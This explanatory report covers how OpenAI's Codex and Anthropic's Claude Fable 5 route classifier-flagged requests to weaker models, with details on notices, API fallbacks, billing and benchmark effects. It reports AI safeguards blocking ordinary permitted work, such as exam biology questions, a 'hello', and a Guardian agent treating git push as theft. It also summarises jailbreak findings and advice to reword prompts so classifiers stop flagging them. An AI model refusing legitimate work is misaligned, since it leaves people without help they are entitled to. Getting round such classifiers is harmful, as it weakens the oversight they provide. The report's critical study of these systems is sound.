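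By October 2026, ChatGPT's main chat models were GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro and business customers and GPT-6 Luna for the free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI didn't mention switching conversations to another model for safety when it announced the change, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still does this for paying subscribers.

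## OpenAI's rerouting of suspected hacking requests in Codex

OpenAI began overriding users' choice of model in Codex, its programming agent, when it suspected hacking. The change came with GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. It was meant to protect other people from what a user might do with the model, whereas ChatGPT's router overrode users' choices to protect the users themselves.

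### A rating given as a precaution

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a High model as one that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new model could do this. But the company couldn't rule it out, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests.

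GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out an attack in several steps. It completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. These networks are easier than real ones, with fewer distractions and less monitoring. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its own multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

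In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for treating a model as High when the company can't show otherwise. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4. The approach seems right, since the alternative is to wait for a serious attack. But it means developers put up with false alarms because of a danger OpenAI only suspected.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let people automate their use of the model at scale. The first people affected were therefore mostly paying ChatGPT subscribers who used Codex.

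### From a flagged request to a flagged account

The first layer of protection is the model's training. OpenAI sorts hacking-related requests into three levels:

| Level | Examples | What OpenAI trains the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or ordinary security work | Help fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploits, large-scale scanning | Help, but leave out the risky details |
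| Harmful actions | Malware, theft of credentials from other people's systems | Refuse |

The second layer consists of two classifiers. A fast one checks only whether a prompt or answer is about cybersecurity, and OpenAI set its threshold to flag at least 90% of such material. Flagged text goes to a slower reasoning model, which assigns it a level. If the text is assigned one of the top two levels, OpenAI can send the request to GPT-5.2.

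OpenAI tested the slower classifier on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 37.1% of its flags on prompts and 24.1% of its flags on answers were correct. The wrongly flagged prompts were low-risk or harmless. OpenAI says it chose to catch as much as possible and accept lower precision. Everyday requests are easier to judge than these test cases, but far fewer of them are dangerous, so the share of correct flags in real use could be higher or lower.

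The false alarms can also harm security. OpenAI lists them among its remaining risks because each one gives reviewers more to check and can delay them in finding a real attacker.

In the third layer, OpenAI counts strikes against each account. In February, much of the rerouting applied to whole accounts, so a developer whose account crossed the threshold could get GPT-5.2 for every request, even one to move a button. OpenAI says in *Cyber Safety*, part of its Codex documentation, that affected users can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex through its identity checks, and that it plans to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases.

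Rerouting makes sense because it gives a suspected attacker GPT-5.2, which anyone could already use, so the new release adds no danger. This reasoning depends on GPT-5.2 being worse at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex, and the evidence for that is mixed. Of the 11 OpenAI simulated networks that both models attempted, GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten and GPT-5.2 completed seven. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 did better at attacking networks (100% versus 86%) and at finding and exploiting flaws (80% versus 72%). Irregular ran the two models in different software, so the comparison is rough.

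Skilled attackers could also get past the classifier. OpenAI's hired testers found six jailbreaks in 1,375 hours that worked on all the sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to find one that used a single message and, with up to 200 tries per request, succeeded on about 78% of a test set supplied by OpenAI. thezvi concludes that many more such jailbreaks exist and that OpenAI is counting on inconvenience to deter attackers. Inconvenience can still help, since OpenAI can investigate and ban accounts that keep trying. But the classifier also inconveniences honest developers, who have no reason to learn how to evade it.

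### Slow answers and a name in the log

On 12 February a developer asked on the forum Hacker News whether OpenAI was silently sending GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2. The post, *Ask HN* (2026), describes a working day on which Codex suddenly became much slower in the afternoon and its answers felt very different. The developer turned on detailed logging and found this in the record of a completed answer:

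```json
{"status": "completed",
 "model": "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11"}
```

The real entry is much longer, but the model field is enough to show which model responded. The change in speed alone would have been weak evidence of rerouting. Another user, in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, had found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that launch-day traffic was the cause.

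The Hacker News developer passed OpenAI's identity check, and the rerouting came back anyway.

Developers who discussed the rerouting online reported that some of that month's flags came from a bug at OpenAI, which had marked accounts for "cyber abuse" by mistake. They said OpenAI seemed to have fixed it, so most of those affected didn't need to do anything. OpenAI's Codex documentation doesn't mention the bug. It does say that OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that forecast assumes the safeguards work as intended, so it can't be used to estimate the effects of a malfunction.

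Developers couldn't tell the bug from an ordinary false positive, even though the two called for different responses. Someone affected by the bug only had to wait, while someone whose normal work resembled hacking would probably keep triggering the classifier and had good reason to complete the identity check. Without an explanation from OpenAI, a developer could easily submit an identity document to solve a problem that was about to disappear.

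### The notice that came after the safeguard

OpenAI mentioned the rerouting in the system card on the day of release. But the card is a long technical report, and most developers were more likely to read the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In it, the company said that classifiers would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security work "may be impacted", but it didn't mention a change of model.

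OpenAI added notices inside the product later and in stages. In a passage included in the forum thread, it was still only planning notices for all versions of Codex. By the time it wrote the *Cyber Safety* page, the newest test version of Codex CLI, which runs in a terminal, had a notice, and OpenAI promised one everywhere else within days. *Commit graph*, a copy of the public record of changes to Codex's code, shows that on 17 February, 12 days after the release, the engineer Shijie Rao added a signal called "model/rerouted" so that other programs built on Codex could display the switch.

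About seven hours later, Rao changed how Codex detected a switch, to make false positives less likely. Codex had been checking the model name in two places, one of which could apparently give a misleading result. For a short time, some people were rerouted without notice, and others may have been notified of rerouting that hadn't happened.

Developers' suspicion is easy to understand because, although the policy was public, OpenAI didn't notify them when it rerouted their requests. Without a notice, a developer who gets slow, clumsy answers may spend an afternoon looking for other causes before she opens a log. Finding the sentence in the system card later is little comfort, because it shows that OpenAI knew this could happen and left her to find the cause herself. She may also have told colleagues that GPT-5.3-Codex is disappointing, based on work that GPT-5.2 did. Some subscribers also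 said they hadn't agreed to pay for a worse model.

The security argument for not notifying users was weak here. A provider can have a good reason to stay silent, since a notice helps an attacker work out which wording the classifier caught, but in this case the log always showed which model was used, and anyone able to carry out a serious attack could read it. The missing notice mainly affected people who didn't think to check the log, and for them the rerouting was a hidden intervention. OpenAI's quick work on notices suggests that it had launched the safeguard before the rest was ready and wasn't trying to hide it. Delaying the rerouting might have meant delaying the model, because OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at this level, but adding a line of text on the screen would have been a small change to the launch.

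### False flags from spring to autumn

The notices didn't make the classifier more accurate. By April, flagged users saw a banner about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code. One user was rearranging an interface, another was preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a third was working on a video downloader that used his own browser cookies. An OpenAI employee thanked one of them for reporting the flag and said the report would help tune the classifier.

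Others wrote on OpenAI's forum about warning emails. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a subscriber says he had used Codex only for ordinary web pages. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, xiehysh says they had been testing a service on their own servers, which looks much more like an attack. These are the users' own accounts of their work, and they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

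Vaughan thinks the classifier reacts to security words, and advises developers to rephrase their requests and describe their defensive purpose in a project file. The first classifier sorts by topic, so a word like "token" might send a harmless request to the second. But the second is a reasoning model, and users can't see why it flagged them, so the list of words to avoid is guesswork. If rewording reliably prevented flags, attackers could use it too.

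In July a different part of Codex, an automatic reviewer called Guardian, began blocking ordinary work. When Codex needs permission for an action, such as running a command outside its restricted workspace, either the user or Guardian can approve it. Guardian is an AI agent with written instructions. Unlike the hacking classifier, which looks for users who may be hacking others, it checks the actions Codex is about to take on the user's behalf.

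OpenAI gave Guardian new instructions in the 9 July version. Vaughan writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that Guardian then treated a normal "git push", the command that uploads finished code to a shared store, as an attempt to steal data. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July and, in the release note as Vaughan quotes it, blamed "a prompting regression". The note confirms that the new instructions made Guardian worse, but not which commands it blocked. Vaughan's source for the git push problem is the release notes of the faulty version, which is odd because users would have found the problem only after that version came out.

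A developer would need different remedies for Guardian's mistakes and the classifier's, though Vaughan treats them as one crisis. Someone blocked by Guardian could install the corrected version, but updating didn't help anyone whose account was flagged, because the classifier runs on OpenAI's servers.

### From a forced switch to an optional one

OpenAI had by then withdrawn both models involved in the February dispute from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers. In a thread about the withdrawal on OpenAI's forum, KenkoGeek (2026) was asking for GPT-5.3-Codex back on 2 June. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed what happens to a flagged request:

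| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.6, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After a flag | GPT-5.2 answers | An extra check runs, then the answer continues or stays hidden |
| Use of a weaker model | OpenAI decides | The user can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna |
| What the user sees | At first nothing, later a notice | A message that the check can take extra time |

This is a clear improvement for a user at the screen, who knows why the answer is late and can either wait for the chosen model or switch to a faster, weaker one. It helps less when Codex is running unattended, since nobody is there to choose. OpenAI also planned to link Codex and ChatGPT once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, so that risky-looking requests in Codex could lead to extra checks on the same user's ChatGPT conversations. Clicking thumbs-down on a mistaken check sends feedback but doesn't immediately lift the checks on the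 account.

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, describes continued complaints from users who remained flagged in unrelated sessions, and from flagged users who couldn't complete the identity check meant to help them. The 5 August version added a notice and stricter default permissions for people who select OpenAI's specialised hacking model. These changes limit what Codex can do on a computer but don't correct the classifier.

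OpenAI's reason for the safeguards has since become stronger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, says that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold for "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In February, OpenAI's concern was a lesser danger that it could not rule out.

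OpenAI hasn't stopped forced rerouting either. Its promise that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control" covers only the retry option. OpenAI warns customers with verified access, in troubleshooting advice written after the release of GPT-6, that its systems may still block, slow or reroute their requests. Customers may now see a message that a fallback model took over to reduce the risk of abuse. OpenAI first advises anyone who gets a safety message to confirm which model they were using.

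## How Claude Fable 5 hands flagged requests to another model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with Codex. OpenAI began rerouting requests before it had an on-screen notice, but Anthropic promised from the start to tell users each time. The exception was a limit on AI development work, which Anthropic hid at first but agreed within days to make visible.

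### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to anyone, with classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). It first offered Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards removed, to the members of Project Glasswing, a selected group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both versions launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

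Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos 5 don't quite agree. The launch post says its safeguards are lifted "in some areas", while an Anthropic developer guide says it doesn't include the safety classifiers at all. The launch post also announced a programme that would give biology researchers the model without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards. The post calls that version Mythos 5 in one passage and Fable 5 in another, so customers can't tell from the name alone which safeguards apply.

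Anthropic made the classifiers broad so it could release the model quickly. At launch they covered most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. The company argued that an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, was much better than a refusal. It reported that more than 95% of early sessions involved no switch between models. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to find new jailbreaks and identify false positives.

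### Notices in Anthropic's apps

The apps switch models automatically. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Claude reruns the blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. In September 2025, ChatGPT did not consistently show subscribers such a label.

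The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back to Fable. The switch may not last unless the user first edits the flagged message.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory, so a user can cause a switch without typing anything suspicious. A student who asks for a summary of ten articles might be switched to Opus because one of them describes work with a virus, and she may not know which one.

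Users can turn automatic switching off, which ChatGPT's router didn't allow. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the request or send it to a weaker model. Fable won't answer the flagged request under either setting, so the argument against an off switch in ChatGPT, that people in a crisis might use it, doesn't apply here.

### Refusals and fallbacks on the API

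On the API, developers get a fallback only if they ask for one. Suppose the code-review firm uses Fable, and the classifier flags a customer's question about whether an attacker could get past her login routine. Without a fallback, the firm's program receives a successful response (status 200) with the `stop_reason` "refusal" and often no text. The `stop_details` field gives the policy category and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation but not to write software that depends on its wording, which can change.

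There are five named categories. The substitutes below are the ones Anthropic's apps use for Fable models:

| Category | What it covers | Substitute | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Malware, exploits and other hacking | Opus 4.8 | No |
| "bio" | Dangerous lab methods and other biological harm | Opus 5 | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Work that could help build competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
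| "reasoning_extraction" | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | None | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | Not stated | No |

The category can also be empty, and Anthropic says this is a normal value that programs should expect.

The list of categories has grown since the launch. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) named only "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction". The "frontier_llm" category resulted from the dispute over the hidden limit. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's promise during that dispute that the API would give a reason for each refusal under the limit. Anthropic has also become stricter about distillation. At launch it planned to pass suspected attempts to Opus 4.8, but it now blocks requests for the model's reasoning outright.

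A developer who wants a fallback adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request. The value "default", which Anthropic introduced on 24 July, lets the company choose a substitute according to the category. Alternatively, the developer can name up to three models for the API to try in order. If Fable declines and Opus 4.8 answers, the response looks like this, with many fields left out and the rest rearranged:

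```json
{"model": "claude-opus-4-8",
 "stop_reason": "end_turn",
 "content": [
   {"type": "fallback",
    "trigger": {"category": "cyber"},
    "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"},
    "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"}},
   {"type": "text", "text": "..."}],
 "usage": {"iterations": [
   {"model": "claude-fable-5", "type": "message",
    "output_tokens": 0},
   {"model": "claude-opus-4-8", "type": "fallback_message",
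    "output_tokens": 264}]}}
```

The first line identifies the model that answered. The fallback block marks the handover and gives the names of both models and the reason. The `iterations` list records each attempt. Here, Fable wrote nothing and Opus wrote 264 tokens. The `stop_reason` is "end_turn", as it is for any finished answer, so a program that checks only for refusals will treat this response as an ordinary success.

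Making developers opt in seems right, because many have tested their product on one model and may prefer no answer to an answer from another. But a developer who doesn't know about the setting may leave users looking at a blank screen. Disclosure also works differently than in the apps, because Anthropic tells the developer about each switch and the developer then decides whether to tell its customers.

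### What this does to a developer's software

Because error monitoring misses refusals, Anthropic recommends that developers log every refusal and every answer from a substitute, and set an alert for when the two counts diverge. Some programmers prefer to make refusals behave like errors. Willison (2026) announced in *llm-anthropic 0.28* that his library for using Claude now raises a special exception whenever Claude returns a refusal. The exception stops a program unless its code handles it.

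Developers must turn on fallbacks in each request because there is no account-wide setting, and they can easily miss one. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as a "retry" button often build their own requests and may omit the setting. Sub-agents also need the setting. If one sub-agent gets a refusal and moves to Opus, the others stay on Fable, so a single job can contain work by both models.

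Fallbacks can also fail if the substitute model is overloaded or the developer has used up their allowance of requests to it. The API then returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly. The code-review firm might see fallbacks work in testing but get refusals at busy times.

#### Answers that change author halfway

A classifier can stop Fable partway through an answer. If Opus takes over a streamed answer as the fallback, it continues from the text the user has already seen, but it doesn't get Fable's reasoning. If the answer isn't streamed, the API drops Fable's partial answer and Opus starts from the beginning.

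A handoff during a streamed response can make a developer's records wrong. The stream's opening event names the model that is about to write. If Fable starts and Opus finishes, that event still names Fable, and only the fallback block and the final usage record show the change. In June, when a classifier stopped a streamed request before any output, the API sent no event to mark the switch. It now puts the fallback block first.

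When Fable is working as an agent, the classifier may stop it partway through a command to edit a file. The program that should carry out the command usually can't read an unfinished one, so developers have to discard it. But they must keep the fallback block exactly where it was, because the API uses the block's position to check the reasoning around it and can reject the next request if the block is missing.

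#### The hour after a fallback

After a fallback, the API sends later turns of that conversation straight to the model that answered. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It saves the developer from paying and waiting for an attempt that Fable's classifier would probably decline again. For about an hour, the API stores the substitute's name and a hash (a short code computed from the conversation so far), but not the messages themselves.

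Later turns that Opus answers have no fallback block because Fable never declined them. A program that counts these blocks would report one fallback even if Opus also wrote the next 20 answers. The developer can find those answers by looking for "fallback_message" in the `iterations` list.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing and says the API may try the original model again at any time. A long conversation could move from Fable to Opus and, after a break, back to Fable. Each move to Opus also loses Fable's reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that this can make the first turn after a switch slower and more expensive.

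#### Tests and contracts that assume one model

A test score for Fable can reflect Fable alone or Fable with a substitute model answering the requests it refuses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports one coding test of Opus 5 and Fable 5 in which Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the classifiers refused. The software firm Zapier tested the later Opus 5.5 without a substitute and counted every refusal as a failure, which Anthropic notes lowered the model's score. Both methods are legitimate, since the first is closer to what customers with fallbacks get and the second to what customers without them get. Anyone comparing models therefore needs to know which method the tester used.

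Contracts raise a similar problem. If the code-review firm has promised to process a bank's code only with models the bank has approved, the "default" setting is a poor choice, because Anthropic can change its recommendations and doesn't publish the routing for each model. The firm should name an approved substitute or accept refusals.

In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said the safeguards' interventions were part of the reason his users were looking for alternatives to Claude.

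### Who pays for a refusal

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), on 2 June the company stopped charging developers for requests that a classifier refused before Claude had written anything. On 24 September it resumed charging for such refusals in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories. It charges for them like any other request, at the price of the model that declined.

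Anthropic says the purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. Someone searching for a jailbreak may send thousands of variations on a forbidden question, and if refusals are free, they pay nothing to learn which ones fail.

The cost of a mistake depends on the category. Suppose a developer sends Fable 5.2, released in November at $8 and $40 per million tokens, a new request with 100,000 tokens of input and gets a 2,000-token answer. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both cost $5 and $25. If each model counts the text as the same number of tokens and no earlier processing can be reused, the charges are:

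| What happens | Fable 5.2 | Opus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | $0.88 | None | $0.88 |
| "cyber" refusal, then Opus 4.8 answers | None | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| "bio" refusal, then Opus 5 answers | $0.80 | $0.55 | $1.35 |
| "bio" refusal, no fallback | $0.80 | None | $0.80 |

The wrongly flagged biologist gets the weaker model's answer and pays about 53% more than Fable's answer would have cost. Without a fallback, she pays $0.80 and gets no answer, and a program that automatically retries the request on Fable three times would probably raise the charge to $3.20. Anthropic's billing rules make no exception for mistaken flags.

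If the classifier stops an answer partway, the developer pays for the input and the output Fable had already written, whatever the category. At the same input length, the developer would pay $1.00 for a harmless security question if the classifier stopped the answer after 5,000 tokens.

The charge looks like a weak deterrent to a determined attacker. A 500-token attempt costs $0.004 on Fable 5.2, so 10,000 attempts cost $40. The biologist's single long request costs as much as 200 such attempts. Hacking attempts are still free if the classifier stops them before any output, even though Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get past the safeguards. The charge may do more against distillation, which takes a very large number of requests.

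#### The claim that few of these refusals are mistakes

Anthropic chose the three categories because it finds few false positives in them. Its developer documentation refers to "low volumes" of false positives, while the help page for the apps says these categories have the lowest false positive rates. The volume can be low even when most flags are mistakes, as with a classifier that flags 100 requests a day, 60 of them wrongly. "Lowest" only compares the categories with each other, and neither page gives a number.

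The claim also depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Anthropic says the biology safeguards catch a large fraction of dual-use questions in fields such as virology and drug design, and it doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. If it counts those flags as correct, a drug designer doing legitimate work pays for refusals that aren't counted as false positives. Anthropic had narrowed the biology classifier seven weeks before the charges resumed, which made harmless biology questions less likely to trigger it.

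Refusals for reasoning extraction could affect developers who have no interest in distillation. Programmers often ask models to write out their reasoning before an answer because this can improve the result. Anthropic lists a field called "reasoning" in the requested output as a common cause of these refusals, and a system prompt can include that instruction in every request. If a program sends 10,000 such requests a day of 2,000 tokens each, and Fable 5.2 refuses them all, the developer pays $160 a day and gets no answers. No other model answers these requests, so the developer has to change the prompt. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead, or reading the summary of the model's reasoning that the API can supply.

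#### A credit for switching models

Providers usually keep the processed form of a conversation in a cache so that later turns cost less. Each model needs its own cache, so switching models normally means paying to process the whole conversation again. Writing to a short-lived cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading from one costs a tenth of that input price on most Claude models. For 100,000 tokens on Opus 5, writing costs about $0.63 and reading about $0.05.

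Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund of the difference. The refusal includes a one-time code for claiming the credit. Automatic fallbacks apply the credit without extra work, but a developer who builds the retry must send the code with it within five minutes and leave the conversation, instructions and tools unchanged.

The cache also reduces the charge for the refusal itself. If Fable 5.2 has already cached the 100,000 tokens, reading them costs $0.02 instead of $0.80, so a mistaken biology flag is expensive mainly when the request is long and not yet cached.

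### The same design on later models

Anthropic has since put classifiers of this kind on cheaper models as well:

| Model | Substitute for flagged requests | Automatic fallback on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 for hacking; Opus 5 for biology and AI development | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 for hacking | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 for hacking; Opus 5 for biology and AI development | Yes |
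| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | The developer must arrange one | No |

Anthropic chooses substitutes based on what it thinks each model could help someone do. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks, so it doesn't hand biology questions to another model. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable's and passes flagged questions to Opus 5. The substitutes have their own safeguards and can also refuse. Even Sonnet 5, which stands in for Sonnet 5.5, has real-time safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic describes it as the first Sonnet model with them.

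When a request to Opus 5.5 falls back to another model, the developer can pay more for a weaker model's answer. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than either of its substitutes, and Anthropic charges the substitute's price for the fallback answer. A developer whose request is wrongly flagged therefore pays 25% more per token for that answer.

Automatic fallback also depends on where the developer buys access. It works on Anthropic's API and on the version of Claude that Anthropic runs through Google Cloud, but not for batches of queued requests. Amazon Bedrock offers only the credit, and AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* tells developers to send the retry themselves. Anthropic's software development kits can automate the retry on any platform once the developer lists the substitute models.

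Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, has neither automatic fallback nor the credit, so a developer who retries a refused request pays in full to fill the substitute model's cache. Anthropic designed Haiku for products that send many requests and need fast answers, so even a low false-positive rate could mean many retries.

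## What the Fable 5 classifiers blocked by mistake, and how they were retuned

Anthropic expected Fable 5 to hand many harmless requests to Opus, because it had set the classifiers to catch them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the "safety margin" and explains it using hacking as an example. The classifiers are meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as those to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as those to look for vulnerabilities in software. They also stop the harmless requests that most resemble these, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

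A wide margin catches some harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise miss. It also limits the harm from many jailbreaks, because they move the boundary only a little and, with a wide margin, unlock mostly harmless material. Anthropic worries more about jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and most about universal ones.

### Why Anthropic widened the margin

Anthropic wanted to sell the model before it had finished the classifiers. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

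Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because the new model could do more real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

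Legitimate and dangerous biology can also look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier given only one step of such work can't easily identify the work's purpose.

The trade seems reasonable for a short period. Programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner, and biologists still had Opus 4.8, so they were no worse off than before the launch. The trade becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, especially for people who pay for Fable and keep getting Opus.

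### Under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for biologists and security engineers, because the average also includes people who never raise either subject. If these two groups accounted for 4% of sessions, and all of their sessions but no one else's involved a fallback to another model, the average would be 4%. That is within Anthropic's figure, but these customers would never complete a session on the model they had chosen.

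The figure also counts each flagged session only once, even if a flag on the first message leaves the next 40 answers to Opus. It includes correct flags, so it isn't a false positive rate.

Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a research institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even when he typed only "Hello" (quoted in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). Files or memories about his work may have set off the classifiers before he had asked anything. He said the switch was silent, although Anthropic had promised to tell users each time.

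Security staff also complained, including Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. He told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. This is defensive work, though it involves much of the same material as an attack.

The software engineer Osmani collected odder cases. Fable sent him to Opus when he asked "What is a cell?", wanted help with nicotine withdrawal, named a variable "DNA" or asked Fable about its favourite lobe-finned fish. He also thought that any text containing the letters "bio" set off the classifier, but his example, "dependency", doesn't contain them, which shows that users who see only the flags can easily guess the wrong rule.

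### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic check from June 2026. The tester took 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code. Opus answered all of them. Fable's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
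|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question concerned natural selection among giraffes. Another asked how long the body takes to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise.

Half the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, so the 36% isn't an estimate of how often Fable refuses harmless questions in general. In those subjects the classifiers blocked 43 of 60 questions (72%), which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back.

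The tester claims that the classifier blocked school biology more than virology, based on the four virology questions that got through. If the classifier treated both subjects alike and let 4 of the 30 questions pass, all four would come from the same subject about 10% of the time by chance. The tester also took the first 15 questions on each subject instead of a random sample, so a few similar questions in a row could have affected the result. The data fit equal treatment of the two subjects about as well as they fit stricter treatment of school biology.

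Equal treatment would still be a serious problem for a biology tutor. But Anthropic has since said that it deliberately launched with nearly all biology blocked, so the classifier was mostly working as intended when it produced the blocks that the tester calls a "mis-fire".

The computer security result is also easy to overinterpret. Exam questions test concepts, while Lee's blocked work involved actual systems, and Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch hacking tasks. Even for exam questions, 15 out of 15 passing is consistent with a block rate as high as about 18%.

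The blocked questions produced a usage-policy error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had said its apps would switch to that model automatically. The tester doesn't explain why they didn't. In a job that uses several agents, one such error could stop the whole run, which is much worse than getting a slightly weaker answer.

### How testers scored two models under one name

Companies that compare models had to decide whether to count Opus's answers towards Fable's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes what several of them did. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. It counted those answers, and Fable came first with a score of 64.9.

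Vals AI, another testing company, calculated scores both ways:

| Test | With Opus 4.8 as fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Opus correctly answered the questions that make up the gap of 37.6 percentage points, so the classifiers must have stopped Fable on at least 37.6% of the test. The overall index hardly moved because few of its tasks set off the classifiers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA, two other academic knowledge tests and the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the benchmarks mainly affected.

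A law firm choosing a model can therefore rely on the index under either method. But the 93.18% score came from two models, so a chemistry tutor will score closer to 55.56% unless the company that makes it turns on fallbacks.

#### The numbers for Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on projects that professionals had already completed at work. An agent gets up to five hours on a virtual computer to produce the required files, and mostly automatic checks decide whether it passes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5, running in Claude Code, refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

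These figures don't combine. With 35% of tasks diverted, the total should be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%

Rounding can't account for the missing percentage point. To reach 22.0%, the diverted share would have to be only about 15%.

Sun and colleagues confirm the total of 22.0% but don't report the diverted tasks separately. Their public set has 152 tasks. A pass rate of 22.8% fits 23 out of 101 tasks, and 17.6% fits 9 out of the remaining 51. The article also gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 23.8%, apparently on the tasks Fable did alone, which fits 24 out of 101. So the safeguards probably did divert about a third of the tasks. But the two groups add up to 32 passes, while 22.0% of 152 is about 33.5. Sun and colleagues repeated some runs, and the half task suggests that they averaged them, while the breakdown may come from a single run.

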